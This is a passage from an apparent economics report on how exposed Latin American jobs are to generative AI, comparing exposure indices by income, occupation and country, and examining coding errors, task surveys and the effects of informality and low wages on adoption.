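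### Why the indices part at higher incomes

Ciaschi and colleagues also sorted people by household income per person, first into five equal groups and separately into poor and non-poor, using the older poverty line of $6.85 a day.

| Household income per person | AIOE | GBB | C-AIOE | GENOE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poorest fifth | 5.69 | 0.21 | 4.42 | 0.27 |
| Second fifth | 5.76 | 0.23 | 4.44 | 0.28 |
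| Third fifth | 5.83 | 0.26 | 4.48 | 0.29 |
| Fourth fifth | 5.91 | 0.28 | 4.50 | 0.29 |
| Richest fifth | 6.10 | 0.33 | 4.52 | 0.28 |
| Poor | 5.70 | 0.21 | 4.42 | 0.27 |
| Non-poor | 5.93 | 0.28 | 4.49 | 0.28 |

On the AIOE and GBB indices, exposure rises with income across the whole distribution. The gap between the poorest and richest fifths is about a third of the distance between the least and most exposed occupational groups on the AIOE, and a fifth of that distance on the GBB. On the C-AIOE it is only about 6%, and a finer breakdown shows exposure levelling off around the 80th income percentile. On the GENOE, exposure rises slightly with income and then falls.

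The three measures diverge as income rises because the mix of office jobs changes. Suppose teachers take the place of general clerks higher up the income scale. The AIOE hardly changes, rising from 6.40 to 6.43. GENOE falls from 0.68 to 0.17 because GPT-4o rated teachers as much harder to replace. The C-AIOE falls from 5.55 to 4.44 because teaching involves more responsibility and personal contact. Doctors, lawyers and managers, who are more common in the richest fifth, have a similar effect.

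Ciaschi and colleagues conclude that the upper middle of the income distribution may face the greatest threat, because people there have enough schooling to do office work but are less likely to be in professions that AI would assist. The same turning point appears when they sort workers by education. All four indices rise up to about 13 years of schooling, roughly the end of secondary school, and then the C-AIOE and GENOE start to fall.

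The evidence for this is fairly thin. On GENOE, the third and fourth fifths score only 0.01 above the richest fifth and 0.02 above the poorest, and those differences are calculated from rounded figures. GENOE's high scores for machine operators, which may reflect ordinary automation, also raise the average for households that depend on factory work. Of the ten sectors that Ciaschi and colleagues compare, low-technology manufacturing has the highest GENOE score but only the seventh-highest AIOE score.

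The C-AIOE has a different problem. It ranks domestic service second of the ten sectors, while the AIOE and GBB rank it last. The adjustment barely lowers the scores of jobs that require little training and carry little responsibility, and the AIOE gives even purely physical jobs a score above 5. A domestic worker therefore has an above-average C-AIOE, although AI can do very little of her work. This partly explains the flat line between poor and rich households, so the line is not good evidence that the poor are nearly as likely to be replaced as the rich.

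Azuara and colleagues' results give some independent support to the idea that exposure peaks below the top. On α, which counts only tasks that a chatbot can speed up without extra software, GPT-4's ratings put postgraduates below people with a first degree in all three countries. In Peru, the exposed share of tasks falls from 14.9% to 10.9%. The human ratings show no such fall, so the result depends on who rated the tasks.

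### How many jobs are exposed?

Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta (2024), in *Buffer or Bottleneck?*, made the first detailed estimate for the region, using the GBB index and surveys from 22 countries. They sorted jobs into three exposed groups:

- 2 to 5% of jobs have automation potential. Women and younger workers hold more of them, particularly in finance, insurance and public administration.
- 8 to 12% have augmentation potential, mainly in education, health and personal services.
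- 14 to 21% fall into the "big unknown", where AI could end up either helping the worker or doing most of the job. Shops, hotels and restaurants have many of these jobs.

Each range runs from the lowest country to the highest. The working paper puts the total at 30 to 40%, but the three groups add up to between 24% and 38%, which is closer to the 26 to 38% that the World Bank and the ILO gave in their summary of the research. Most of the total consists of jobs whose future the researchers could not classify. An earlier global study estimated the region's exposure at 2.5% for automation and 12.8% for augmentation.

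Estimates for a single country can be much further apart. Mexico has the most estimates, and they range from under 1% to 77% of jobs.

| Source | What it counts | Share of Mexican jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Azuara and colleagues | At least half of the tasks exposed to a chatbot alone | 0.7% |
| Aristegui Noticias | Medium or high exposure | 4.9% |
| Azuara and colleagues | At least half of the tasks exposed, with extra software at half weight | 11.0% |
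| OECD | Jobs that generative AI could affect | 19% |
| IDB, using GENOE | Jobs exposed within a year | About 27% |
| Azuara and colleagues | At least a tenth of the tasks exposed, with extra software at half weight | 77.4% |

The three rows from Azuara and colleagues all use GPT-4's ratings and the same survey of Mexican workers, and differ only in the counting rule. Lowering the threshold from half of a worker's tasks to a tenth multiplies the share of workers counted as exposed by seven. Including software that developers could build on top of a chatbot raises the share from 0.7% to 11%. The share also depends on who rates the tasks. By GPT-4's ratings, 13% of Mexican workers have at least a fifth of their tasks exposed to a chatbot alone, compared with 28% by the human ratings.

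Azuara and colleagues then lowered the scores to reflect how well each country can adopt new technology. The share of workers with at least 40% of their tasks exposed dropped from 34% to 9% in Mexico and from 27% to 20% in Chile, leaving Chile more exposed than Mexico.

The 4.9% comes from the México, ¿cómo vamos? analysis and equals 2.93 million jobs. Juvenal Campos, an analyst at the observatory, said the analysis breaks occupations into tasks and assesses which of them AI could do or make easier today. He warned that a high score does not mean a job will disappear. The figure is close to the top of the 2 to 5% range for automation in the 2024 regional study. Both estimates appear to cover mainly clerical work, and both leave out the much larger number of jobs with some exposure.

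The 19% is an OECD estimate, compared with an average of 26%, according to Ahora Oaxaca's *Analiza la OCDE efectos de la IA generativa en el mercado laboral*. The 19% is about four times the observatory's figure for the same country, even though both concern generative AI.

The Inter-American Development Bank's (IDB's) *Cuáles son los empleos con más probabilidades de verse afectados* estimates that 16 million jobs in Mexico are exposed in the short term and 26 million in ten years. Mexico has about 60 million workers, judging by the observatory's figures, and 16 million is about 27% of them. That share is close to Mexico's average GENOE score of 0.289 in Ciaschi and colleagues' data, so the IDB's total looks like a sum of each worker's likelihood of replacement. If ten workers each had a 30% chance of replacement, this method would count three exposed jobs, whereas a rule requiring a score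 of at least 0.5 would count none. The IDB also extrapolated to the whole region, estimating 84 million exposed jobs within a year and 132 million within ten.

These estimates measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. The low ones are probably more useful for studying poverty, since a job is unlikely to disappear just because AI can speed up a tenth of its tasks. But they can miss workers whose pay would fall as the work became easier or employers needed fewer people to do it.

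### The band just above the poverty line

None of these studies reports exposure for vulnerable households, those living on $8.30 to $17 per person per day. Ciaschi and colleagues separate the poor from everyone else, which puts a shop assistant's family living on $10 per person per day in the same group as a surgeon's. Azuara and colleagues divide workers into fifths by wage, and Gmyrek and colleagues' 2026 study uses fifths of household welfare.

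Income fifths are only a rough substitute for the vulnerable band. By the World Bank's regional shares for 2024, the band runs from about the 26th percentile of income to the 58th, so it covers most of the second and third fifths. In Ciaschi and colleagues' table, these two fifths score 0.23 and 0.26 on the GBB index, against an overall average of 0.26, and 0.28 and 0.29 on GENOE, against an average of 0.28. But the table averages 14 countries, and the band's position varies among them. In Uruguay it runs from about the 6th percentile to the 26th, mostly inside the poorest fifth, while in Peru it runs from about the 36th to the 76th, well into the fourth fifth.

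Most of the labour force in vulnerable households work for a wage, and just over half of the people in these households have at least secondary schooling. Shop assistants, drivers, junior clerks and customer service staff fit this profile, although the studies do not include figures on how many of them live in vulnerable households. The table shows Ciaschi and colleagues' findings for these occupations across the whole workforce.

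| Occupational group | Share of workers | AIOE | GBB | C-AIOE | GENOE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales workers | 13.2% | 6.11 | 0.38 | 4.94 | 0.41 |
| Drivers and mobile plant operators | 5.9% | 5.71 | 0.20 | 4.13 | 0.30 |
| General and keyboard clerks | 2.3% | 6.40 | 0.70 | 5.55 | 0.68 |
| Customer services clerks | 1.9% | 6.44 | 0.64 | 5.29 | 0.52 |
| All workers | 100% | 5.89 | 0.273 | 4.48 | 0.281 |

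Sales workers score above average on all four indices. Because there are so many of them, they account for about 18% of the region's total GBB exposure, more than clerical workers (15%), even though a typical clerk scores much higher.

Whether the vulnerable band counts as heavily exposed therefore depends mostly on how sales work is classified. Gmyrek and colleagues (2026) classify shop sales assistants as exposed, with AI likely to help them talk to customers, keep track of stock or analyse sales. They also count car, taxi and van drivers as exposed. Both jobs fall in the lower gradients, where augmentation is more likely than automation. The Mexican observatory counts only medium and high exposure, and lists selling food among the less exposed activities. Under such a rule, the exposed members of vulnerable households would be mainly clerks and call-centre workers.

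These workers are few, but their families could lose more than the wage if they lost these jobs. Campos points out that office jobs have given young Mexicans a way into formal work, where they start contributing to social security and can prove their income and get credit.

Average scores are a poor guide to who is exposed because a group with a few highly exposed workers can have the same average as one with many slightly exposed workers. If ten of 100 workers are clerks who score 0.70 and the other 90 do manual work and score 0.15, the average is 0.205. AI could do most of the work of those ten clerks, but of nobody in a group of 100 workers who all score 0.205. Ciaschi and colleagues' results suggest that averages are most misleading near the vulnerable band, because AIOE scores vary most around the middle of the income distribution. A middle-income neighbourhood is therefore likely to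 contain both some of the most exposed workers and some of the least.

Researchers could fill this gap with existing data. The surveys that Ciaschi and colleagues use record both household income and each member's occupation, so anyone with access to them could count the clerks, sales workers and drivers who live on $8.30 to $17 a day. They could also count how many of these workers' families depend on a single exposed wage.

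## Does the same job title mean the same tasks everywhere?

Most exposure estimates for Latin America give a bookkeeper in Lima the same score as a bookkeeper in Chicago. This makes sense only if the occupation codes in a Peruvian survey refer to the same jobs as the codes used to assign the scores, and if people in those jobs do roughly the same work. The published figures contain some visible coding errors, which have little effect on national averages but a larger effect on estimates for some poor workers. Differences in the work itself are harder to measure, and researchers who have tried disagree about their size.

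### Matching the codes

Researchers apply the AIOE, C-AIOE and GENOE scores to Latin American surveys using a crosswalk from the American occupation codes to ISCO-08, and usually another from ISCO-08 to each national survey's codes. Many codes have no exact counterpart. If one American code covers two international occupations, both get the same score. If several American codes fall under one international occupation, the researcher has to average their scores, and the result depends on the weights.

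Street vendors show what can go wrong. Ciaschi and colleagues give these scores for three occupational groups:

| | AIOE | C-AIOE | GENOE | GBB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Street sales and service workers | 6.16 | 4.90 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Other sales workers | 6.11 | 4.94 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Science and engineering technicians | 6.03 | 4.20 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

Street vendors are more exposed to AI than engineering technicians on the AIOE, but less exposed on the GBB index. The crosswalk from US occupations to ISCO-08 is a likely cause. The three indices that need it give street vendors almost the same score as other sales workers, while the GBB, which scores ISCO-08 occupations directly, separates them clearly. The US classification has a single code for door-to-door sales workers, news and street vendors, and related workers, so the street vendors' score probably reflects door-to-door sales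 work. The crosswalk may not be the whole explanation, since the AIOE also gives fairly high scores to any job that involves a lot of talking.

An error like this barely changes a national average. Street workers make up 2.5% of Peru's workforce, so lowering their AIOE from 6.16 to 5.60 would lower the country's average by about 0.01. But the error could badly distort a study of poor households, because many of the affected workers live in them.

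The national crosswalks add errors. Ciaschi and colleagues used an official table from the statistics office for Argentina, built their own for Brazil and Mexico, and adapted existing ones for Chile, Colombia and Peru. The Colombian version also uses a person's schooling to help choose the occupation code, so the link between schooling and exposure there is partly a product of the coding.

Building trades employ 4.3% of workers in the average country but only 0.6% in Colombia, where construction, mining and transport labourers are unusually common. Many Colombian bricklayers are probably recorded as labourers.

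Bolivia has no street vendors in the data, although three quarters of its workers are informal. Its other sales workers make up 15.0% of employment, close to Peru's 15.9% for street vendors and other sales workers combined, so Bolivia's vendors are probably coded as other sales workers. Bolivia also has 30 skilled farmers for every farm labourer, while Peru has about one. If half of Bolivia's farm workers were labourers and it had Peru's share of street vendors, its average GBB score would fall by about 0.015, which is most of the 0.017 gap between the two countries. Differences in coding could therefore explain almost all of Bolivia's higher exposure, although Peru may really have more labourers.

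The surveys that Ciaschi and colleagues use for Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico, the region's largest economies, record occupations only by two-digit codes, which divide them into 40 broad groups. One group, sales workers, includes market stallholders, street food sellers, supermarket cashiers and call-centre salespeople. They all get the same AI exposure score, although AI could do far more of a call-centre salesperson's job than a street food seller's.

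For the seven countries with four-digit codes, Ciaschi and colleagues repeated the analysis with the detailed scores and found much the same pattern. The countries rank in the same order on the AIOE, but the GENOE ranking is less stable, with Uruguay moving from fourth to first. The test also provides little evidence about Brazil or Mexico, because the two-digit scores are averages over these seven countries. If Brazilian sales workers are more often cashiers and less often stallholders than those in the seven countries, the average score will be too low for them.

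Gmyrek and colleagues (2026) avoid the American codes because the ILO–NASK index uses ISCO-08. For each country without detailed codes, an algorithm picks a similar "donor" country based on job mix, internet use, region, income and population, and applies the donor's average scores. Mexico doesn't need a donor because its labour force survey has four-digit codes. Ciaschi and colleagues use Mexico's income and expenditure survey, which is better suited to measuring poverty but has less detail on occupations.

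### The evidence from Chile

Even a perfect crosswalk would show only that two people have the same job title. To find out whether they do the same work, researchers need surveys that ask workers what they do. The main one is the OECD's Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC), which tests adults in reading and mathematics and also asks how often they do things at work such as filling in forms, using email or solving complex problems.

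Ciaschi and colleagues used PIAAC to compare the United States with Chile. They fitted a model on American workers to predict the AIOE of each worker's occupation from their reported reading, writing, numeracy, computer use, planning, influencing others, learning at work and freedom to organise tasks. The model also included education, age and gender. They then applied it to Chilean workers' answers. If Chilean accountants read and use computers much less than American ones, their predicted score should be lower.

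They estimated the formula with LASSO, a type of regression for cases with many possible predictors. An ordinary regression chooses the weights that bring the predictions as close as possible to the actual scores. With a long list of questions, it also picks up accidental patterns in the sample. LASSO adds a charge for every weight that is not zero:

minimise Σᵢ (AIOEᵢ − b₀ − Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |bⱼ|

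Here xᵢⱼ is worker i's answer to question j, and bⱼ is the weight on that question. A larger λ makes the penalty matter more. A question that improves the prediction too little to offset its penalty gets a weight of zero and drops out of the formula.

The predicted scores of Chilean and American workers were broadly similar in most two-digit occupations, and Ciaschi and colleagues took this as support for using American scores in Latin America. They show the comparison as a chart and give no statistic for how closely the scores match, so it is hard to judge how similar they are.

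The test's design also makes it more likely to find similarity. Because education is one of the predictors, a Chilean accountant's degree raises her predicted AIOE even if her work involves less analysis than an American accountant's. LASSO also shrinks the weights it keeps, which tends to pull all predictions towards the average. The test covers only the AIOE. Ciaschi and colleagues suggest that a Chilean C-AIOE could be computed by applying each occupation's American θ to the predicted AIOE, but this would assume that responsibility, face-to-face contact and the other components of θ are the same in both countries.

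Gmyrek and colleagues compared the seven countries with four-digit occupation codes in their PIAAC data (Belgium, Chile, Czechia, France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain). In all seven, occupations more exposed to generative AI involve more computer use and less manual work, and the pattern is similar across countries. But at every level of exposure, Chilean workers report more interpersonal tasks, such as advising, persuading and selling, than workers in the other six countries. This could make some Chilean jobs harder to automate than their European equivalents, or Chileans may answer such questions differently.

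### Scoring workers instead of occupations

Lewandowski and colleagues also start from American workers in PIAAC but reach a much less reassuring conclusion. They compute a score for each worker from what that worker reports doing, whereas the standard AIOE gives one score to a whole occupation.

The method uses 35 of the 52 abilities in O*NET, those that matter most for AI or that survey answers can approximate well. For each ability, it estimates how the ability's relevance in an American worker's occupation varies with the worker's answers to between three and eight PIAAC questions from a list of 18. It multiplies each ability's predicted relevance by its exposure to AI, adds up the results, and divides by the number of abilities that matter in the occupation. The same formula is then used to score workers in other countries.

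The formula calculates how relevant written comprehension is to a worker's job from only three questions: how often she uses email, plans her own activities and gives presentations. Take two secretaries who plan their own activities every day and never give presentations. One uses email daily, which adds 0.192 to the 0.206 she gets for planning, for a total of 0.398. The other never uses email and gets 0.206, so written comprehension counts as about half as relevant to her work.

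Across American occupations, the new scores have a correlation of 0.91 with the original AIOE, so replacing O*NET's descriptions with survey answers changes the scores little. Lewandowski and colleagues applied the formula to 53 countries. For poorer countries they added the World Bank's STEP survey of urban adults, and for China they added a similar urban survey. They predicted scores for another 55 countries from national statistics such as income per person and internet use.

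Lewandowski and colleagues express the results in US standard deviations, with the average American worker at zero. When every country gets the standard AIOE, workers in the least developed countries score about 0.5 below the average American worker, only because they hold different jobs. When the scores reflect what workers report doing, the gap grows to 0.8. If American scores follow a bell curve, the average worker in those countries would move from about the 31st percentile of American workers to about the 21st. To check that the change came from the tasks and not from the new formula, the researchers gave every country the American averages from the new formula. The results stayed close to those of the standard AIOE.

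To see how much of each country's gap with the US comes from tasks, researchers split the gap into three parts. An invented example with two occupations shows how this works.

| | US share of workers | US score | Other country's share | Other country's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | 60% | 0.50 | 40% | −0.30 |
| Manual work | 40% | −0.75 | 60% | −0.95 |
| Average | | 0.00 | | −0.69 |

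The within-occupation part keeps the American job mix and changes only the scores: 0.6 × (−0.80) + 0.4 × (−0.20) = −0.56. The between-occupation part keeps the American scores and changes only the job mix: (−0.2) × 0.50 + 0.2 × (−0.75) = −0.25. These add up to −0.81, a larger gap than the actual −0.69. The remaining +0.12 is the interaction, which arises because office jobs, whose scores fall furthest, also employ a smaller share of workers in the other country.

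In the real data, differences within occupations account for 78% of the variation between countries and the job mix for 31%, while the interaction between them reduces the total by 9 percentage points. The paper's introduction lists the job mix at 22%, which is the 31% minus the interaction.

The 78% estimate is uncertain. An earlier version of the study, *Workers' exposure to AI across development* (March 2025), covered 103 countries and put the contribution of task content at about 47%. In both versions, task differences widen the gap between rich and poor countries, but the size of their contribution evidently depends on the data and the method.

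Because STEP covers only cities, Lewandowski and colleagues left skilled farm workers out of the survey data for every country. Leaving them out probably makes the job mix look less important than it is, and tasks more important, because farming is one of the largest differences between the job mixes of poor and rich countries. Skilled farm, forestry and fishery workers make up 23% of employment in Bolivia and 14% in Peru.

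### What this means for Latin America

Lewandowski and colleagues chart country scores but don't list them, so the best guide to the region is each country's income group and the type of data behind its score.

| Country | Source of its task scores | Income group in the study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chile | PIAAC, two rounds | High, lower tier |
| Mexico, Peru, Ecuador | PIAAC, first round | Upper-middle |
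| Colombia | STEP, cities only | Upper-middle |
| Bolivia | STEP, cities only | Low or lower-middle |
| Uruguay | Predicted | High, lower tier |
| Brazil, Dominican Republic | Predicted | Upper-middle |
| El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras, Paraguay | Predicted | Low or lower-middle |

Most Latin Americans live in upper-middle-income countries, where the correction should be smaller than in the poorest countries. That group, which also includes China and Turkey, has 34% of the workers in the study, but only 24% of the most exposed quarter of jobs worldwide and 26% of the least exposed quarter. Its workers are therefore concentrated in the middle of the exposure range.

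The study has no survey data for Brazil, the region's largest economy, so Brazil's scores come from equations that Lewandowski and colleagues estimated separately for each broad occupational group. The equations explain 84% of the variation in scores for managers and more than 75% for professionals and technicians, but 57% for clerks, 39% for service and sales workers, and only 25% for elementary occupations such as cleaning. The predictions are therefore least reliable for the jobs that people in poor and vulnerable households tend to hold.

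Exposure scores need the most correcting for managers, professionals and technicians, the groups with the largest differences between rich and poor countries. A manager in a poor country reports much less analysis and computer work than one in a rich country. For clerks and for service and sales workers, exposure hardly changes with national income except in the very richest countries, particularly in Scandinavia, where it rises sharply. Clerks have the highest exposure at every income level. Exposure in elementary jobs follows no consistent pattern.

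This is fairly encouraging for studies that apply American scores to vulnerable households. Members of these households are more likely to be shop assistants, drivers and junior clerks than managers, and the scores for clerks and sales workers seem to change little between a middle-income country and a moderately rich one. The scores are probably too high for the managers and professionals further up the income scale. Correcting those scores would make exposure rise less steeply with income at the top than it does under the AIOE and GBB.

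Workers in the same occupation also differ within a country, which could matter more for informal workers. Lewandowski and colleagues compared workers in the same two-digit occupation, holding constant factors such as age, literacy and sector. Those with a university-level education scored 0.40 US standard deviations above those with only primary schooling. People with the strongest reading skills scored 0.13 above those with middling skills. Women scored 0.13 below men, although they scored higher than men before the comparison accounted for occupation.

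A single score per occupation hides differences in tasks among workers with the same job title. Informal workers tend to have less schooling than formal ones, so an informal bookkeeper is probably less exposed than a formal bookkeeper. The exposure gap between formal and informal workers would then be wider than the one Ciaschi and colleagues report, which comes entirely from differences in occupation. This is a guess based on schooling, since none of the regressions include informality. The regressions also leave out Chile, because some of the other variables were not available.

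### Less analysis in the same occupation

Gmyrek and colleagues studied the same problem in 46 countries, using PIAAC data for 31 and STEP data for 15. They grouped the survey questions into a few types of task, following a scheme that economists have used since the early 2000s to study computers and work. The most relevant type here is non-routine analytical work. In PIAAC, the measure of this work combines how often people read things such as letters, manuals and professional journals with how often they face problems that take at least half an hour to solve.

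In high-income countries, workers in occupations with higher exposure on the ILO–NASK index do more analytical work, up to gradient 3, the second most exposed category. In middle-income countries, workers do less of it at every exposure level, and the amount changes little as exposure rises. A financial analyst and a filing clerk therefore differ less in how much analysis they do in a middle-income country than in a rich one. At the same exposure level, workers in poorer countries also report less computer use and more manual work.

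Finally, Gmyrek and colleagues adjusted the exposure scores. They estimated how an occupation's exposure relates to its computer use, routine manual work, analytical work and interpersonal work. They used a generalised additive model, a regression that allows each relationship to be a curve instead of a straight line. They then replaced each occupation's score in each country with the one the model predicts from its tasks there.

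After the adjustment, average exposure rises much more steeply with income per person. Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fall far in the ranking, while Japan and Singapore move up. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that the standard scores probably overstate exposure in poorer countries.

The adjusted scores were not used to re-sort occupations into the four gradients, because the gradients also depend on how much task scores vary within an occupation, which the model does not predict. The headline counts, such as the 26 to 38% of Latin American jobs exposed to generative AI, therefore have no adjusted version. They are probably too high, but nobody has worked out by how much.

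The choice of tasks also affects how to read the adjustment. Gmyrek and colleagues describe analytical work as the main area where generative AI could help workers, so having less of it mainly means less potential for augmentation. They also measured routine cognitive work, meaning structured and repetitive tasks that AI might take over from clerks, but left it out of the adjustment. If a clerk in Quito does less analysis and more repetitive form-filling than a clerk in Madrid, her adjusted score will be lower even though AI could do more of her job.

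### How good are the surveys?

The two studies that find large task differences both rely on the PIAAC and STEP surveys, so they are not fully independent. They also share these surveys' limits, which are most serious for the poorer countries.

PIAAC interviewers ask how often a worker reads reports or uses email, with five possible answers from never to every day. In STEP, most of these questions allow only yes or no, so someone who sends one email a month and someone who sends fifty a day both answer yes. STEP also has more missing data. On average, 38% of people gave no answer to the reading questions, compared with less than 1% in PIAAC.

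Gmyrek and colleagues dealt with this by using a method from Caunedo, Keller and Shin, three economists who harmonised the two surveys in a 2023 article in the World Bank Economic Review. The questions about computer use are identical in both surveys, and almost everyone answered them. Caunedo and her co-authors therefore estimated, from PIAAC, how each type of task relates to computer use:

task score = α + β × computer use

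They then used α and β to fill in task scores for everyone in STEP. As a check, they compared these scores with scores from the raw STEP answers and found a strong correlation.

The method limits what anyone can learn about Bolivia or Colombia. Gmyrek and colleagues report that workers in STEP countries do less analysis, but this finding is based on those workers using computers less. A Bolivian shopkeeper who works out prices, negotiates with suppliers and keeps accounts in a notebook gets a low score for analysis because he has no computer. The adjusted exposure scores for these countries largely reflect computer use, split into four measures and then combined into one.

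Lewandowski and colleagues make more use of the STEP answers by matching the questions one by one and estimating a separate set of weights for the simpler answers. But when they scored the PIAAC countries again using only the questions and answers available in STEP, the country averages had a rank correlation of 0.69 with those from the full version. A country could therefore move several places in the ranking because of the questionnaire alone.

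The formula also depends heavily on computer use. Email use feeds into the estimates for 31 of the 35 abilities, including static strength, where daily email lowers the predicted relevance. Unsurprisingly, computer use comes out as the main reason for differences between countries, accounting for 24 to 45% of the variation. None of the 18 questions covers messaging apps, so a woman who runs a clothing business from her phone counts as doing no digital work.

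It is debatable whether exposure should depend on equipment. Suppose two clerks both record supplier invoices, one in accounting software and the other in a paper ledger. AI could technically do the work of both, since it can read a photograph of a paper invoice. The clerk with the ledger is less likely to lose her job soon because her employer would first have to change how the business runs. Lower computer use partly reflects different tasks and is partly an obstacle to adopting AI, and the scores from PIAAC and STEP can't separate the two. The obstacle could disappear quickly. Lewandowski and colleagues compared two rounds of PIAAC data from 13 high-income countries and found that exposure rose between the early 2010s and the early 2020s in all but Hungary, mainly because people in the same occupations were using computers more.

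The data for Latin America are old. STEP interviewed workers in Bolivia and Colombia between 2012 and 2014, and the first round of PIAAC ended in 2018. Only Chile has taken part in the newer round. Many offices and shops in the region have probably digitised since then, especially during the pandemic, so part of the gap with rich countries may have closed, although rich countries have digitised further too.

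### Do the studies really disagree?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of countries. Chile is a high-income country and the least informal of the 14 that Ciaschi and colleagues study. If task content changes with national income, as the other two studies find, Chile should differ least from the US. The Chilean result is therefore compatible with a large gap in Bolivia or Honduras, and it only weakly supports the conclusion Ciaschi and colleagues draw from it, that American scores apply to Latin America as a whole.

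The most striking figures in the studies that cover more countries come from the poorest ones. Almost all of Latin America is richer, so the gap of 0.8 standard deviations should not be applied to Mexico or Brazil. The right correction for them is probably between almost nothing and 0.8, and larger for professionals than for clerks.

The evidence is strongest for how occupations rank by exposure. Clerks are rated as more exposed than builders and cleaners in every country and with every method, so researchers can use the American scores with some confidence to identify the most exposed broad groups. Counting the jobs above a fixed threshold is riskier, because small errors in the scores can move a large occupation, such as sales work, across it.

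None of the three studies separates formal from informal workers within an occupation, the comparison that matters most for Latin America. An average for Peruvian sales workers combines supermarket cashiers with people who sell vegetables from stalls, so it could match the American average even if neither group does the same work as American sales workers.

### A test that would settle more

A better test would compare the tasks of three groups of workers with the same occupation code: Americans, formal workers in a Latin American country and informal workers in that country. The difference between the first two groups would show the effect of the country, and the difference between the last two would show the effect of informality. Researchers could then compare both with the differences between occupations. If informal sales workers differ from formal ones by as much as sales workers differ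 from cleaners, a single score for the occupation is misleading.

Much of the data and code for this test already exists. PIAAC covers Mexico, Peru and Ecuador, and its interviewers ask whether people are self-employed and roughly how many people work at their workplace. The smallest size band goes up to ten people, so the test could only approximate the productive definition of informality, which uses a cutoff of five. STEP could add the cities of Bolivia and Colombia, as long as researchers use the original answers and not scores inferred from computer use. Researchers could also reuse the code that Gmyrek and colleagues have published, including the part that builds the task measures.

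The main difficulty is sample size. PIAAC samples typically contain a few thousand workers per country. Based on the job shares that Ciaschi and colleagues report, a sample of 3,000 Peruvian workers would include about 14 general clerks and 400 sales workers. Adding samples of the same size from Mexico and Ecuador would bring the totals to roughly 90 clerks and 1,150 sales workers. Most of the clerks would be Mexican, and probably few would be informal. The test could therefore be useful for sales workers, whose exposure is the most disputed, but would reveal very little about clerks.

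Comparing sales workers would also require four-digit occupation codes. With two-digit codes, a difference in tasks between formal and informal workers might arise only because one group includes more cashiers and the other more stallholders, not because people in the same job do different tasks. A short set of task questions in a national household survey would avoid both problems. Peru's survey already records four-digit occupations, informality and household income for a large sample, so a dozen extra questions about reading, calculating, writing and phone use would be enough to compare formal and informal workers in the same job, and to make the same comparison among families just above the poverty line.

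## Do informality, low pay and poor internet access hold AI back?

Exposure to AI affects a job only once someone starts using an AI tool. In the household described earlier, the husband is a clerk at an insurance company and the wife is a self-employed electrician. His employer has computers, digital records and enough clerks to make new software worth installing. She works alone and probably has no office equipment more advanced than her phone. Economists expect workplaces like hers to adopt AI more slowly, and some have tried to estimate how much this changes the number of jobs that are at risk or stand to gain.

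### Small firms, low wages and missing computers

Informal businesses usually have little capital and nobody whose job is to choose or run software. A basic licence for ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot costs $20 to $30 per user per month, according to Gmyrek and colleagues' 2024 study of the region. Systems that connect AI to a firm's own data can cost much more. Someone who earns $250 a month would spend 8% of it on a $20 licence, while an American who earns $4,000 would spend 0.5%. Small firms also offer less training, and public schemes that help companies adopt technology rarely reach them.

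Low pay is a barrier because replacing a worker has to save money. Suppose a system that does a clerk's work costs $1,000 a month, including installation, supervision and fixing its mistakes. An American firm that pays its clerk $4,000 would save $3,000, but a firm in Lima that pays $500 would lose $500. Svanberg and colleagues, cited in the 2024 study, calculated that even in the United States most businesses would not yet find it worthwhile to automate exposed tasks with computer vision.

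That result may not apply to office work. Computer vision often needs cameras and special training for each workplace, whereas a language model comes ready-made. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) says that the price of output from a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 to a few cents between 2022 and 2024. Most of the $1,000 in the example would therefore go to the people who install and check the system, who earn less in Lima. If the total cost there were $300, replacing the clerk would save money. Low wages probably protect clerks less than they protect warehouse workers, whose work takes machinery to automate.

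Lack of equipment is a more basic obstacle. A worker without a computer or internet connection can't use a chatbot, and accounts kept on paper are hard to automate.

Unions can also slow adoption by negotiating limits on layoffs and reassignments. Ciaschi and colleagues find that 9.4% of employees belong to a union in the Latin American countries with survey data on membership, ranging from 3.8% in Honduras to 14.1% in Bolivia. The US share is 10.9%, so unions do little to distinguish the region from the US, although they may matter a lot in particular industries.

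### An adjusted exposure score

Ciaschi and colleagues combine informality, union membership and relative wages in one number, φ (phi), and use it to lower a worker's exposure score:

φ = (I + S + W) ÷ 3

adjusted exposure = A_min + (A − A_min) × (1 − τφ)

- A is the usual score of the worker's occupation, and A_min is the lowest score of any occupation.
- I is 1 if the worker is informal by the productive definition, and 0 otherwise.
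- S is 1 if the worker belongs to a union, and 0 otherwise.
- W is 1 for the tenth of occupations with the lowest pay relative to the US, 0.5 for the next tenth, 0.25 for the one after that, and 0 for the rest.
- τ (tau) sets the strength of the adjustment, from none at 0 to the maximum at 1.

Suppose the clerk leaves the insurance company to keep the books for a three-person hardware shop. Clerks score 6.40 on the AIOE, and cleaners have the lowest score, 5.33. His new job is informal, but he is not in a union and clerks are not among the low-wage occupations, so φ is one third. With τ at its maximum, his adjusted score is 5.33 + (6.40 − 5.33) × ⅔ = 6.04, which is still above the regional average of 5.89 and just below the unadjusted score for sales workers, 6.11.

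On the GBB index, where the lowest score is 0.10, the same calculation lowers the clerk's score from 0.70 to 0.50. On both indices, his score falls by a third of the gap between his occupation's score and that of the least exposed occupation.

| A general clerk who is | I | S | W | φ | Adjusted AIOE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal, not in a union | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.40 |
| Formal, in a union | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 6.04 |
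| Informal, not in a union | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 6.04 |
| Informal, not in a union, where clerks are a low-wage occupation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 5.69 |
| Informal, in a union, where clerks are a low-wage occupation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.33 |

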